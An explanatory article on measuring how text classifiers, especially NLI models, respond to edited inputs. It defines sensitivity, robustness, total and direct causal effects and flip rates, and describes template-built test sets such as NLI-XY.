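# Testing whether text classifiers respond to the right features: total causal effect, sensitivity and robustness

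## What these tests ask of a classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed list of categories. For example, a spam filter sorts messages into spam and not spam, and a sentiment classifier sorts reviews into positive and negative. The classifier computes a probability for each category, such as 0.92 for positive and 0.08 for negative, and outputs the most probable category as the predicted label. Some classifiers are neural networks trained for a single task, and others are general language models prompted to choose from a short list of answers.

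The usual measure of a classifier is held-out accuracy. Developers set aside part of a labelled dataset before training, run the trained classifier on it, and calculate the share of predictions that match the gold label, which is the correct answer according to the task's rules or human annotators. But Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) that held-out texts often contain the same biases as the training data, so a classifier that learned to rely on an accidental pattern of wording can still score well. An alternative is to edit one feature of the input and count how often the output changes.

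Much of the evidence for doing so comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how one sentence, the premise, bears on the truth of another, the hypothesis. The label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, contradiction if it makes it definitely false, and neutral if it does neither. For example, the hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" contradicts the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock".

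### A right answer for the wrong reason

That pair comes from the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), a standard dataset. Crowd workers received a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. A quick way to contradict a caption is to negate it, and many workers evidently did. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong indicators of contradiction. One can put a number on such a giveaway by taking all hypotheses that contain a word *w* and computing the share that carry a label *l*:

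p(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*)

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports a share of exactly 1 for contradiction for the phrase "nobody is".

Clues of this kind let a classifier label many examples correctly without seeing the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it labelled 67% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got 69% with a neural network, and beat the most-common-label guess on six of the ten NLI datasets they tested. The problem remains when language models replace the crowd workers. When Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited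 Natural Language Inference*, had three models write the hypotheses, classifiers without the premise reached 86 to 96%, and negation words again appeared among the contradictions.

These patterns in the data don't show whether a classifier with access to both sentences relies on the same clues, and the early evidence on negation is mixed. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) read through a sample of 100 errors by one of the best models of the time and traced 13% of them to negation words. In one example, the premise said that enthusiasm for the Broadway production of *The Lion King* "dwindles", and the hypothesis said that the show "is no longer enthusiastically attended". The hypothesis follows from the premise, but the model predicted contradiction. They then appended "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in a test set,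 which doesn't change the gold label. Accuracy fell by about 23 percentage points on average across six models, but the additional errors were wrong answers of "neutral", not "contradiction". They suggested that the edit, besides adding "not", had reduced the overlap in wording between the two sentences by adding other new words, and that the reduced overlap had the stronger effect.

### Change when the label changes, stay when it does not

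A program could output "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains a negation word, and some other label otherwise. It would label the bamboo seller example (shortened here) correctly, but two edits to the example would show that it responds only to the negation word.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Gold label | Program's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman is selling bamboo sticks. | She is not taking money for her sticks. | contradiction | contradiction |
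| A woman is giving away bamboo sticks. | She is not taking money for her sticks. | entailment | contradiction |
| A woman is selling bamboo sticks. | She is letting people have her sticks for free. | contradiction | another label |

The second row is a label-changing edit: the new premise makes a different answer correct, and the output should have moved with it. The third row is a label-preserving edit. The hypothesis has new words but still contradicts the premise, and the output should have stayed put. Sensitivity is how often the prediction changes under label-changing edits, robustness how rarely it changes under label-preserving ones. (Sensitivity here has nothing to do with the medical statistic of that name.)

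A tester needs to measure both sensitivity and robustness, because a classifier can be perfectly robust by giving every input the same answer, or perfectly sensitive by changing its answer at every edit. Even when an edit changes the correct label and the classifier changes its answer, the new answer may be wrong, so some studies also check whether the answers before and after the edit are correct.

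For some years researchers worked mainly on robustness. They introduced typos, paraphrased sentences or added distracting ones, and looked for predictions that changed without good reason, a failure known as oversensitivity. The opposite failure, undersensitivity, received less attention. In *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020) deleted words from SNLI premises and measured one NLI model's confidence in its answer. For a fifth of the test set, they could delete 78% or more of the premise without lowering that confidence.

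It isn't obvious what a good classifier should do with text that is missing most of its words, because such text is hardly normal input. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) therefore swapped words for others of the same type. One passage described how the Spanish captured Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. Asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to, their model answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. When they replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", it gave the same answer with 99% probability. With a large search budget, they found a swap that kept the answer and raised its probability for up to 95% of the questions they attacked. A question counts towards that figure if any one of a great many swaps succeeds, so the figure reflects the worst case and not the typical edit. Some of the successful swaps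 also failed to produce a sensible question with a different correct answer. In the sample they inspected, only 51% of the swaps that replaced ordinary words did so, compared with 84% of those that replaced names.

Human editors can do this better. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to revise film reviews and NLI pairs so that a different label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One neural network trained on the original film reviews scored 79.3% on original reviews and 55.7% on revised ones. BERT, a much stronger pretrained language model, lost less accuracy on the revised reviews but more than 30 points on NLI pairs with a revised premise. Kaushik and colleagues wanted the revised texts chiefly as additional training data, and training on original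 and revised texts together recovered most of the loss.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, turned the same idea into a recommendation for testing. They proposed that dataset builders should make small edits to test items that typically change the gold label but leave the incidental wording in place. A contrast set is the cluster of near neighbours this creates around one item. They built such sets for ten datasets and found that models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original tests. One person could often produce a thousand edited items in about a week. They also acknowledged a limit that applies to all testing by example: a contrast set can show that a model goes wrong near a given item, but it cannot confirm that the model is right there, because nobody can write out every neighbour.

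CheckList, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues presented in the same year, combines both kinds of edit in one framework. It borrows from behavioural testing in software engineering, which checks a program's outputs for chosen inputs without needing access to its internals. An invariance test applies an edit that preserves the label. A directional expectation test applies an edit that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the wrong one. Two of their tests on recognising duplicate questions edit the same feature, a person's name. BERT's accuracy on the standard test set for this task was 91.1%. Changing the name in both questions should leave the answer the same, but BERT's answer changed in 11.8% of cases. If the name changes in only one question, the two are no longer duplicates, yet BERT still labelled them as duplicates in 35.1% of cases.

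### Observing a feature and setting it

These tests measure cause and effect, and the vocabulary of causal inference makes it easier to say what they measure. Its basic tool is the causal graph, a diagram with one node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable may directly affect another. A missing arrow is the stronger statement, since it rules a direct effect out. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, works through a toy example that needs only a small graph. Restaurant reviews consist of a subject X₁ ("the pizza"), a linking phrase X₂ ("was" or "was not") and a description X₃ ("too greasy"). Y is the sentiment of the review, and U stands for whatever shaped the text, such as the tastes of the people who write reviews. Slightly simplified, the graph is:

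X₁ ← U → (X₂, X₃) → Y

A mediator is a variable that lies on a path from a cause to its effect. Here X₂ and X₃ are mediators, because the reviewers' tastes affect the sentiment of the text only through the words they choose. U is also a confounder of X₁ and Y. It affects both, so they can be correlated even when neither affects the other.

Suppose half the reviews in a collection are about pizza and half are about sushi, and that 80% of the pizza reviews are positive but only 20% of the sushi reviews are. If we observe that a review's subject is "pizza", the probability that the review is positive is P(Y = positive | X₁ = pizza) = 0.8. Now suppose we change the subject of every review to "pizza" and leave the rest of the text alone. "The sushi was disappointing" becomes "The pizza was disappointing", which is still negative. No review's sentiment changes, so half the reviews are still positive.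 The do-operator denotes setting a variable instead of observing it, so we write this result as P(Y = positive | do(X₁ := pizza)) = 0.5. Setting the subject to "sushi" also gives 0.5, so the subject has no effect on the sentiment. Setting one variable while leaving the others unchanged is called an intervention, and in a test of a text classifier the intervention is an edit to the input.

Besides correlating with the label without affecting it, a feature can have a decisive effect on the label and show no correlation with it. Suppose a collection consists in equal parts of the positive phrases "was delicious" and "was not greasy" and the negative phrases "was greasy" and "was not delicious". "Not" occurs in one positive phrase and one negative one, so its presence gives no information about the label, and the same holds for "delicious" and "greasy". Yet adding or removing "not" reverses the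 sentiment every time.

Eisenstein built the example in response to a 2021 proposal, from a group again led by Matt Gardner, that every simple correlation between a single input feature and the label in a language task should count as spurious. Such correlations are nearly unavoidable. They disappear for all words at once only if the dataset is as perfectly balanced as the four phrases above, and the number of balances required grows with the variety of the language. In ordinary reviews, both "pizza" and "delicious" will correlate with positive sentiment. The correlation for "pizza" is an accident of who wrote the reviews and may well reverse in another town, whereas the one for "delicious" comes from what the word means. We can't distinguish these two cases from the counts alone.

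Distinguishing features that are relevant to a label from those that merely correlate with it takes knowledge of the task. A film's cast may predict whether its reviews are good, but swapping one actor's name for another should not change the sentiment of a review. A person knows this from understanding what sentiment is, not from word frequencies. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes a case with higher stakes, in which a research centre trains a classifier to detect diagnoses in patient records from several hospitals. The hospitals differ both in how common the condition is and in how their staff write, so the hospital is a confounder, and the classifier learns to give weight to formatting marks. Its accuracy drops at hospitals outside the training data. Calling the classifier's use of formatting a fault requires first judging that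 formatting is irrelevant to a diagnosis.

The tester has one advantage over the medical researcher, who can never observe the same patient's outcomes both with and without a drug. The tester can run the classifier on both the original text and the edited one and compare the outputs. Knowing whether and how the edit changed the gold label is harder, and requires at least a partial model of the task.

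Negation words can be a shortcut in SNLI, but they can also legitimately affect the label. In Eisenstein's reviews, "not" affects the sentiment, as the adjective does, and in NLI it often decides the answer. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) uses the premise "I do not have any sugar" and the hypothesis "I do not have any brown sugar". The premise entails the hypothesis, but removing the negation from both breaks the entailment, because having sugar doesn't guarantee having brown sugar. In the paper's causal graph, two mediators determine the gold label: the relation between the inserted terms (brown sugar is a kind of sugar) and whether the surrounding sentence supports inference from the general term to the specific or the reverse. The graph can therefore be used to work out whether the answer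 should change when the terms or the surrounding sentence are swapped. Some of the models tested had the opposite fault to the one the SNLI shortcut would suggest, in that their predictions too often stayed the same when a change of context, such as the loss of a negation, had reversed the correct answer.

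## How the causal effect of a text feature is defined

The simplest causal effect is a difference between two averages. Set a variable X to the value x′ for every member of a population and average the outcome Y, then set X to x for every member and average again. The average effect of moving X from x to x′ is

E[Y | do(X = x′)] − E[Y | do(X = x)]

where E stands for the expected value, or average. In Eisenstein's restaurant reviews, half the texts are positive whether we set the subject to "pizza" or to "sushi", so the average effect of the subject on the sentiment is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

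That calculation concerns the true sentiment of the reviews. To study a classifier, we replace Y with the classifier's output. The effect can then be nonzero even for a feature that does not affect the gold label. If a classifier labels 60% of the reviews positive when they are all about pizza, and 45% when they are all about sushi, the subject has an effect of 0.15 on its output.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

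An edit can affect the output along more than one path. For example, adding a negation to a sentence may change the correct answer, but it also adds a word that the classifier may respond to regardless of the sentence's meaning. Judea Pearl, who developed the do-operator, showed how to separate such paths in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001).

One of Pearl's examples is discrimination in hiring. An applicant's sex can affect the decision directly, if the employer prefers men, or through qualifications, if men and women have had different chances to acquire them. Only the direct path is at issue in court. He cites a US ruling in which the test is whether the employer would have acted the same way towards an employee of a different race, age or sex if "everything else had been the same".

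To turn this into definitions, let Z be the mediator, here the applicant's qualifications. Let Y(x, z) be the outcome when X has the value x and Z the value z, and let Z(x) be the value that Z takes of its own accord when X is x. In this notation, which differs slightly from Pearl's, the effects of moving from x to x′ are:

| Effect | Definition | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Total | E[Y(x′, Z(x′))] − E[Y(x, Z(x))] | Change the sex and let the qualifications change with it |
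| Controlled direct | E[Y(x′, z)] − E[Y(x, z)] | Change the sex and give every applicant the same qualifications z |
| Natural direct | E[Y(x′, Z(x))] − E[Y(x, Z(x))] | Change the sex and leave each applicant's qualifications as they were |
| Natural indirect | E[Y(x, Z(x′))] − E[Y(x, Z(x))] | Keep the sex and give each applicant the qualifications that go with the other one |

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, where each variable is a weighted sum of its causes, but not in general. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug helps this patient only if aspirin is present. If we count recovery as 1 and no recovery as 0, the total effect of the drug is 1, because the patient recovers with it and not without it. The natural direct effect is 0, because the drug does nothing if we hold the aspirin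 at its untreated level of zero. The natural indirect effect is also 0, because aspirin does nothing without the drug. The controlled direct effect is 1 if we fix the aspirin at a positive dose and 0 if we fix it at none.

The relation that always holds subtracts an indirect effect in the reverse direction:

total(x → x′) = natural direct(x → x′) − natural indirect(x′ → x)

For this patient, the reverse indirect effect is the change in outcome from keeping the drug and taking away the aspirin. The outcome goes from 1 to 0, so this effect is −1. The total effect is the direct effect minus the reverse indirect effect, which is 0 − (−1) = 1.

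Running a classifier twice on the same case is easy, unlike treating a patient twice. But the mediator that interests testers most is the gold label, and nobody can set a text's gold label separately from its contents. The tester can only look for a different text with the same label.

### The effect of a concept

Many features of a text are not tied to particular words. A reviewer can convey bad service with "rude waiter" or with a long anecdote. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the effect of such higher-level features, or concepts, for classifiers of images. If C is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and f(I) is the classifier's output for the image I, then

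CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

The concept effect is the average effect applied to a concept. In one experiment, a neural network was trained to distinguish pictures of horizontal and vertical bars. In training, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The trained network nevertheless gave the same answer when the experimenters recoloured a bar, so colour had a concept effect of zero. An explanation method based on correlation gave colour a score of 1.0 for the same network.

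Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, brought the definition to text and concentrated on its individual version, which describes the effect on one particular review. Suppose a diner's evening u led to the review x, and we want to know the effect of changing the concept C, say the quality of the food, to c′:

individual effect = E[f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u)] − f(x)

The first term is an average because the same evening with worse food could have led to many different reviews. In practice, a single rewritten review represents them all, and the estimate is the classifier's output for the rewritten review minus its output for the original. An editor might turn "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" into "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The classifier outputs a probability for each possible rating, so the individual effect is a list of differences,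 one per rating, that add up to zero. Averaging these lists over all pairs with the same change of concept estimates the concept effect.

Abraham and colleagues' editors changed one aspect of the meal and held everything else constant. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) use essentially the same formulas in *LIBERTy*, but they let a change in one feature alter the features that depend on it. For a dataset of job applications, they specified a causal graph in which an applicant's gender affects education and work experience, and a language model wrote each application from the resulting values. To change the gender, they recalculated everything that depends on it and had the language model write a new application, keeping the random inputs the same. This gives the total effect of gender. In their graph, gender influences the applicant's quality rating only through other variables, so it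 has no direct effect on the rating, yet they put its true effect at 0.369, compared with 0.913 for age. The size of gender's effect therefore depends on what else the tester allows to change with it.

### Measuring the effect as a distance

All the definitions so far subtract one output from another, but Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, used a distance between outputs. They tested language models on arithmetic word problems, such as how many trees Mark will have if he has 12 in his backyard and plants 13 more. Each problem consists of numbers N, called operands, and a text template T. The template contains the operations O, a single addition in this example, and the surface form S, which is the wording that doesn't affect the operations. The operations and operands determine the gold answer G, and the model outputs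 an answer R.

The operands can affect R by way of G, if the model gets the arithmetic right. They can also affect it directly, for example if the model has seen the number 100 so often in training that it associates it with particular answers. Let P be the model's probability distribution over answers before an edit and P′ the distribution afterwards. Stolfo and colleagues define the causal effect of one edit as

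CE = δ(P, P′)

where δ measures how far apart the two distributions are. They then average over many edits:

TCE(N on R) = E[δ(P, P′)], with new operands n′ drawn from P(N)

DCE(N → R) = E[δ(P, P′)], with new operands n′ drawn from P(N | G)

In both cases P′ = P(R | T, do(N = n′)), the model's distribution for the same template with the new numbers. The formulas for the total causal effect (TCE) and the direct causal effect (DCE) differ only in which new numbers they allow. The total effect allows any numbers, so 12 and 13 might become 40 and 7. The direct effect allows only numbers with the same sum, such as 10 and 15. Similarly, the total effect of the template T allows any new template, while the direct effect of the surface form S allows only templates with the same operations.

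The simplest δ is 1 if the model's most probable answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. The average of δ is the flip rate, the share of edited pairs on which the answer changes.

Pearl's paper contains a precedent for counting changes in this way. Before defining the size of a natural direct effect, Pearl says that one exists in a single case when Y(x, Z(x)) ≠ Y(x′, Z(x)). This inequality ignores the direction of the change, and the share of cases in which it holds is a kind of flip rate. Pearl's definition combines any new value x′ with the old value of the mediator. But the DCE can't always do this, since 40 and 7, for example, can't be paired with a gold answer of 25 when their sum is 47. The DCE therefore covers only edits that leave the gold answer unchanged.

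The printed formula for the TCE also differs slightly from the experiments. The formula draws new operands from all possible ones, including some that leave the answer unchanged, but in the experiments Stolfo and colleagues chose operands that changed it. This hardly matters for their problems, which use whole numbers from 1 to 300. If we redraw the two operands of an addition at random, with the sum also limited to 300, the sum stays the same only about 0.4% of the time.

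With only two labels, the printed formula and the experiments can give very different total effects. If half of all random edits leave the gold label unchanged, a perfect classifier changes its answer only on the other half, so the printed formula gives a total effect of 0.5. The experiments use only edits that change the label, so the same classifier would have a total effect of 1.

### Why a signed average fails for a two-way label

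Positive and negative differences can cancel out when we average them, which can't happen with distances because they are never negative. A very small NLI dataset shows this. It has two contexts, "I have some …" and "I do not have any …", and two word pairs. One pair puts "brown sugar" in the premise and "sugar" in the hypothesis, and the other reverses them. Suppose a classifier labels all four combinations correctly, with 1 for entailment and 0 for non-entailment. We then swap the context and keep the word pair.

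| Context | Term in premise | Term in hypothesis | Output before | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have some … | brown sugar | sugar | 1 | 0 |
| I have some … | sugar | brown sugar | 0 | 1 |
| I do not have any … | brown sugar | sugar | 0 | 1 |
| I do not have any … | sugar | brown sugar | 1 | 0 |

Every swap changes the correct answer, and the classifier's output changes to match every time, so the flip rate is 1. But half of the outputs go from 1 to 0 and half from 0 to 1, so the average output is 0.5 both before and after the swaps. The signed effect of the context is therefore 0, the same as for a classifier that ignores the context.

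More generally, let *a* be the share of pairs on which the output goes from 0 to 1, and *b* the share on which it goes from 1 to 0. Then

signed effect = *a* − *b*

flip rate = *a* + *b*

The two agree in size only if all the changes go in the same direction. For a perfect classifier and label-changing edits, the signed effect depends only on the mix of labels in the original examples. If 70% of them are entailments, those predictions change from 1 to 0 and the other 30% change from 0 to 1, so the signed effect is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.

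Part of the trouble comes from subtracting "before" from "after" when some swaps add a negation and others remove one. We could always subtract the output for the negated context from the output for the plain one, as the definition of the concept effect requires. This helps with some classifiers but not with the perfect one:

| Classifier | After minus before | Plain minus negated context | Flip rate |
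|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always outputs entailment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Looks only at the word pair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outputs entailment for the plain context only | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Always subtracting in the same direction reveals the context's influence on the last classifier, because removing the negation always moves its output the same way. In the perfect classifier, the effect of the context depends on the word pair. Removing the negation raises the output by 1 when "brown sugar" is in the premise and lowers it by 1 when "sugar" is, so the average effect is still 0.

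Taking absolute values stops effects on different texts from cancelling only if we do it before averaging over the texts. In an appendix, Abraham and colleagues define an "absolute" concept effect that averages over texts first and removes the sign afterwards. This prevents the effect of changing good food to bad from cancelling the effect of changing bad food to good, but in the sugar example it gives |0| = 0. Toker and colleagues measure how strongly a model responds to a concept by adding up the absolute differences for each text before averaging over texts, so every text in the sugar example contributes a positive amount. For a two-way label coded as 0 and 1, the absolute difference on one pair is 1 if the output changes and 0 if it doesn't, so the average absolute difference is the flip rate.

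The flip rate depends on how the outputs pair up, and averages don't contain that information. *Preference-based Conditional Treatment Effects and Policy Learning* (2026) proves a closely related point for medical treatments. Suppose half of all patients would do well without a treatment and half would do well with it. If the same patients would do well either way, the treatment improves nobody's outcome. If the two outcomes are independent, it improves the outcome for a quarter of patients and worsens it for another quarter. A trial in which each patient is either treated or untreated would produce the same data in both cases. With a classifier, the tester has both outputs for every pair, so they can count the changes directly.

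Signed effects have another problem when labels have more than two values, because the result depends on how we number the labels. If we code entailment, neutral and contradiction as 0, 1 and 2, a change from entailment to contradiction counts twice as much as a change from entailment to neutral. The flip rate doesn't depend on the numbering.

Signed effects are still useful when the direction matters. Suppose changing the applicant's gender changes a hiring classifier's decision in 10% of cases. The flip rate is 0.1 regardless of direction, but the signed effect is −0.1 if all the changes are from acceptance to rejection and 0 if half go each way.

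Researchers can also choose an outcome whose sign always means the same thing. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Estimating the Sensitivity of Neural NLP Models to Spurious Features*, scored each prediction as correct or incorrect. They gave film reviews random labels and inserted an artificial feature, such as doubled punctuation marks, into reviews with one of the labels. Then they trained a classifier on these reviews and compared its accuracy on test reviews from that group with and without the feature. A positive effect always means that the classifier uses the feature to predict the assigned label. When they inserted the feature into every training review in the group, the effect reached its maximum of 1.0. They call this effect "sensitivity", although the classifier should not respond to the feature.

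Scoring correctness would not fix the signed average in the sugar example, because a perfect classifier is correct before and after every swap and the difference is therefore still 0.

### Two formulas and one set of results

The cancellation problem bears on a published pair of definitions. Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2023), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models*, applied Stolfo and colleagues' approach to NLI pairs built like those in the sugar example. For the total effect of the context C on the prediction Y, they printed a signed difference,

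TCE(C on Y) = E[Y after the intervention] − E[Y before the intervention]

and they gave the word pair a formula of the same form. For the direct effect of the context's surface form, they took the same kind of difference separately for contexts that support inference in each direction, and then averaged the results. Taken literally, the formula for the TCE gives a perfect classifier a total effect of zero on any balanced set of examples. They nevertheless interpreted a high TCE as a sign of sensitivity to changes that matter.

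The 2024 version by Rozanova and colleagues defines a change-of-prediction indicator instead. CP(n, n′) is 1 if the predicted label differs between the original example n and the edited example n′, and 0 otherwise. The total effect is its average over a set 𝓘 of edited pairs:

TCE(C on Y) = (1 / |𝓘|) × Σ CP(n, n′)

Here |𝓘| is the number of pairs, and the sum runs over all of them. The direct effect has the same formula, but with label-preserving edits instead of label-changing ones, and both effects are now flip rates.

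For edits to the word pair, both versions report the same results to three decimal places for all eight models. For example, both report a total effect of 0.613 and a direct effect of 0.343 for roberta-large-mnli, a pretrained language model further trained on a large NLI dataset. The numbers of edited pairs are also identical. The 2024 version states that it defines the effects as they were "concretely calculated", both in its own experiments and in those of Stolfo and colleagues. The 2023 results therefore seem to have been flip rates too, and only the printed formula seems to have been wrong.

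The results also suggest that the reported effects are flip rates rather than signed differences. The direct effects of word-pair edits range from 0.268 to 0.343. Read as flip rates, they mean that the models changed their answers, in any direction, on about three in ten edits that leave the gold label unchanged. Signed differences of this size would mean that such edits raised the share of "entailment" predictions by about 30 percentage points in all eight models.

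### Whether the total effect must exceed the direct effect

The definitions allow the total effect to be smaller than the direct effect, even though the total effect covers every path from the feature to the output, including the direct one. For edits to the context, both versions of Rozanova and colleagues' paper report a ratio of total to direct effect below one for roberta-large-mnli. They concede that this "may seem peculiar" and attribute it to a margin of error, since they drew the two sets of edits independently. That may be the explanation, but the ratio could fall below one even without sampling error.

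Signed effects along different paths can work against each other, so the total effect can be smaller than the direct effect. Pearl retells a standard example about a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis, the formation of blood clots. The pill may raise the risk directly but lower it indirectly, because it prevents pregnancies, which also encourage thrombosis. Suppose that, per 10,000 women, it directly causes three additional cases and prevents two by reducing pregnancies. The total effect is then one additional case, a third of the direct effect. If it prevented three, the total effect would be zero.

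Opposing paths can also make the total effect smaller than the direct effect when we measure both as flip rates. Suppose a two-label classifier is always right about short sentences and always wrong about long ones, and every edit in the test turns a short sentence into a long one. A label-preserving edit keeps the gold label the same but makes the classifier wrong, so its output always flips and the direct effect is 1. A label-changing edit also makes the classifier wrong, but the wrong label for the new sentence is the gold label of the old one, so the output never flips and the total effect is 0. Changing either the gold label or the length alone would flip the output, but changing both leaves it the same.

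The total effect can also validly be larger than the direct effect. A perfect classifier has a total effect of 1 and a direct effect of 0, and for word-pair edits the total effect was larger in all eight of Rozanova and colleagues' models. We therefore can't tell whether someone has defined or calculated the effects properly from which one is larger.

For roberta-large-mnli, the two effects of context edits may have been close together. Among the eight models, it was in the group with the lowest sensitivity to the context and the highest robustness, so it rarely changed its answer after either kind of edit. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that models of this type rely on the word pair and disregard the context. Both effects would be exactly zero for a classifier that always did this, but if it occasionally responded to the context, one effect could be larger than the other by chance.

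## Building edits from templates

To estimate either effect, a tester needs many pairs of texts and must know whether the edit in each pair changed the gold label. Templates, which are texts with blanks, can supply these pairs. If a rule gives the correct label for every way of filling the blanks, a program can write and label thousands of edited pairs without annotators.

Rozanova and colleagues (2024) took their pairs from the NLI-XY dataset, which Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI*. The dataset covers only inferences in which the premise and the hypothesis are the same sentence except for one term.

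### How two features fix the gold label

Every NLI-XY example consists of a context and a word pair. The context is a sentence with a blank, such as "I do not have any …". Filling the blank with the first term of the pair gives the premise, and filling it with the second gives the hypothesis.

The two terms can be related in three ways. In the pair (brown sugar, sugar), the first term is a kind of the second, which we write as brown sugar ⊑ sugar. In (sugar, brown sugar), the second is a kind of the first, which we write as sugar ⊒ brown sugar. In (computer, pomegranate), neither is a kind of the other, which we write as computer # pomegranate.

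Contexts differ in a property called monotonicity. Let f(X) be the sentence with the term X in the blank, and let ⇒ mean "entails". Then the context is

upward monotone if X ⊑ Y implies f(X) ⇒ f(Y)

downward monotone if X ⊑ Y implies f(Y) ⇒ f(X)

The template "I have some …" is upward monotone, because having some brown sugar means having some sugar. The template "I do not have any …" is downward monotone, because having no sugar means having no brown sugar. Linguists call this kind of inference natural logic, and *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (2021) traces its theory to work in the 1980s and early 1990s.

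The monotonicity and the word relation together determine the gold label:

| Context | ⊑ (brown sugar, sugar) | ⊒ (sugar, brown sugar) | # (unrelated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | Entailment | Non-entailment | Non-entailment |
| Downward | Non-entailment | Entailment | Non-entailment |

You can't tell whether a context is upward or downward monotone just by looking for negation words. "You can't live without …" is upward monotone because its two negative expressions cancel out. If you can't live without strawberries, you can't live without fruit. "All … study English" is downward monotone even though it has no negation. If all students study English, all first-year students do.

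To build the dataset, Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues extracted contexts from two existing collections of monotonicity examples. They took most of the word pairs from a third collection and added some phrases by hand, such as (sentence, sentence about oranges). They noted whether each blank needed a singular, plural or mass noun, then inserted each word pair into every context where it was grammatical. Of the 5,356 test examples, 2,169 have the relation ⊑, 2,169 have ⊒, and 1,018 have unrelated terms.

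Combining pairs and contexts in this way makes the two features independent, as *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) points out, so a classifier can't guess a context's monotonicity from the word pair. The combination also makes downward contexts much more common than in ordinary data, at 49% of the test portion. Using a program that looks for words such as negations and quantifiers, Choi (2026), in *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, found expressions that are not upward monotone in only 5.5% of SNLI hypotheses. The share was 33% in MNLI, which covers several genres of text.

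### Desired and undesired paths

Rozanova and colleagues' causal graph has two inputs, the context C and the word pair W. The context has a monotonicity M and a surface form S, which is everything about its wording that doesn't affect the monotonicity. The word pair has a relation R and its own surface form T. G is the gold label and Y is the classifier's prediction.

The desired paths are

C → M → G → Y

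W → R → G → Y

The arrow from G to Y stands for predictions that follow the correct answer. The classifier isn't given G, but its predictions will follow G if it combines monotonicity and relation as in the table above.

The four undesired paths, S → Y, T → Y, M → Y and R → Y, bypass G. S → Y would describe a classifier that predicts non-entailment because the context contains a word that often occurred with that label in training. M → Y would describe one that recognises downward contexts correctly but predicts non-entailment for them whatever the word pair.

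### The four sets of edits

An edit can't change M or R without also changing the wording. Rozanova and colleagues therefore replaced either the whole context or the whole word pair, and sorted the resulting edits into sets by what else changed. For context edits, they drew 400 examples at random, searched the dataset for examples with the same word pair as each one but a different context, and kept those that met the conditions for one of the sets. For word-pair edits, they kept the context and looked for different word pairs.

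| Set | What they replaced | What stayed the same | What changed as a result | Effect | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 𝓘₀ | Context | Word pair, relation | Monotonicity, gold label | TCE of C on Y | 14,270 |
| 𝓘₁ | Word pair | Context, monotonicity | Relation, gold label | TCE of W on Y | 22,640 |
| 𝓘₂ | Context | Word pair, relation, monotonicity, gold label | Surface form only | DCE of S on Y | 20,910 |
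| 𝓘₃ | Word pair | Context, monotonicity, relation, gold label | Surface form only | DCE of T on Y | 25,960 |

The paper gives one example from each set:

| Set | Kept | Before | After | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 𝓘₀ | (fruit, strawberries) | You can't live without … | All … study English. | Non-entailment → entailment |
| 𝓘₁ | There's a cat on the … | (pc, machine) | (tree, fruit tree) | Entailment → non-entailment |
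| 𝓘₂ | (seafood, oysters) | He has no interest in … | I don't want to argue about this in front of … | Entailment → entailment |
| 𝓘₃ | There are no … yet. | (students, first-year students) | (people, women) | Entailment → entailment |

The two sets of context edits contain 35,180 pairs, or about 88 for each of the 400 starting examples, so many of the pairs are not independent. Both sets replace nearly the whole sentence. This makes the direct effect a reasonable comparison for the total effect, because a classifier that reacts to any large change in wording will have a high flip rate on both.

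### The same recipe for arithmetic

Stolfo and colleagues had already used this method for arithmetic word problems. They collected problems from three public datasets, in which each problem is annotated with the operations it requires, and kept those that ask "How many …". A program then turned each question into an unfinished statement, such as "the number of trees that he will have is", so that the language model's next word would be its answer. They checked some of the converted texts by hand. They ended up with 437 templates with two operands and 307 with three.

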